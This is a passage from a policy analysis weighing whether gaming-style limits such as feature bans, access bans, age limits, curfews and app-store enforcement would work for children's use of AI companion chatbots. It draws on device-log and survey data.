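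Private chats are also harder for parents to notice than a game on the living-room television. Among young Americans who used chatbots for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Limits that parents have to switch on will rarely reach these children. This favours a feature ban that the company applies, or a default limit that stays on unless a parent changes it.

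China's regulator controls games through licensing, which would be harder to apply to AI companions. Many small companies make companions, and a developer can build one on another company's language model. Of the 17 AI apps used by at least ten children in Maheux and colleagues' data, seven were marketed for companionship. Character.AI had 128 of the 423 companion app users, counting a child once for each app used, so even a perfect ban on minors by that company would not have affected about 70% of them.

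Age limits did little to keep children off these apps. About a quarter of the children who used AI apps in those data were below the usual minimum age of 13. Scientific American reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, counted more than 100 million downloads of a group of chatbot apps in 2024. Some of these apps set a minimum age of 18, which the magazine says a younger teenager can easily get around. According to CBS News, a role-playing app intended for adults was among teenagers' favourites in focus groups run by Eva Telzer, one of Maheux's co-authors. The app does not seem to have been common yet, since only 17 of the 6,488 children in the device logs had used it.

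The many small apps raise *d* for any rule that only the large companies follow. The effect is largest for an access ban, because it gives children the strongest reason to leave. It also applies to a cap that counts each service separately. Feature bans are the least likely to drive children away, but a small company can ignore them as easily as any other rule. A government would have to enforce any of these rules through the app stores, as China has begun to do.

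Children who lose access to AI companions can easily switch to general chatbots. Gamers had no such ready substitute, because a child who loses access to an online game has to find another one and persuade friends to move. In the device logs, 79% of the children who used any AI app had used ChatGPT. Aura, whose monitoring app supplied those logs, says that 42% of adolescents who use chatbots use them for companionship, according to Michigan Public. Aura sells its app to worried parents, so it benefits from a high figure.

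A ban that covers only companion apps would therefore move many personal conversations to general chatbots. If those chatbots handle distress better, *r* would be below 1 and the ban would help no matter how many children switched. Extending the ban to general chatbots would prevent this shift but take away a tool that most teenagers use for schoolwork. A feature ban that covers every chatbot, like New York's, avoids both problems because children keep the homework help and face the same restrictions on each service.

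The gaming evidence carries over best to late-night use of AI companions. Lost sleep is harmful whatever the chatbot writes, so the lessons about curfews apply almost unchanged. In the device logs, fewer children used AI apps between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. than at any other time, as with games in South Korea. But those hours accounted for about a quarter of the average user's minutes, and the heaviest night-time user averaged 84 minutes a night. A curfew that starts at 9 or 10 p.m. and covers every chatbot on the phone could help this small group. It would need to keep crisis lines and other human help available, since some teenagers rely on their phones to cope at night.

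Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model and run it on their own computer without an account. No company then checks the user's age, counts minutes or filters replies, so feature bans, company caps and access bans all fail. China's gaming rules have a similar gap because they leave out offline games, but an offline game can't replace the friends in an online one, whereas a model running on a laptop can replace most of what a companion app offers. Running a model takes a fairly powerful computer and some technical skill, so few children probably do so now. For those who do, the only limit that could work is one set on the device by an adult who knows the model is there.
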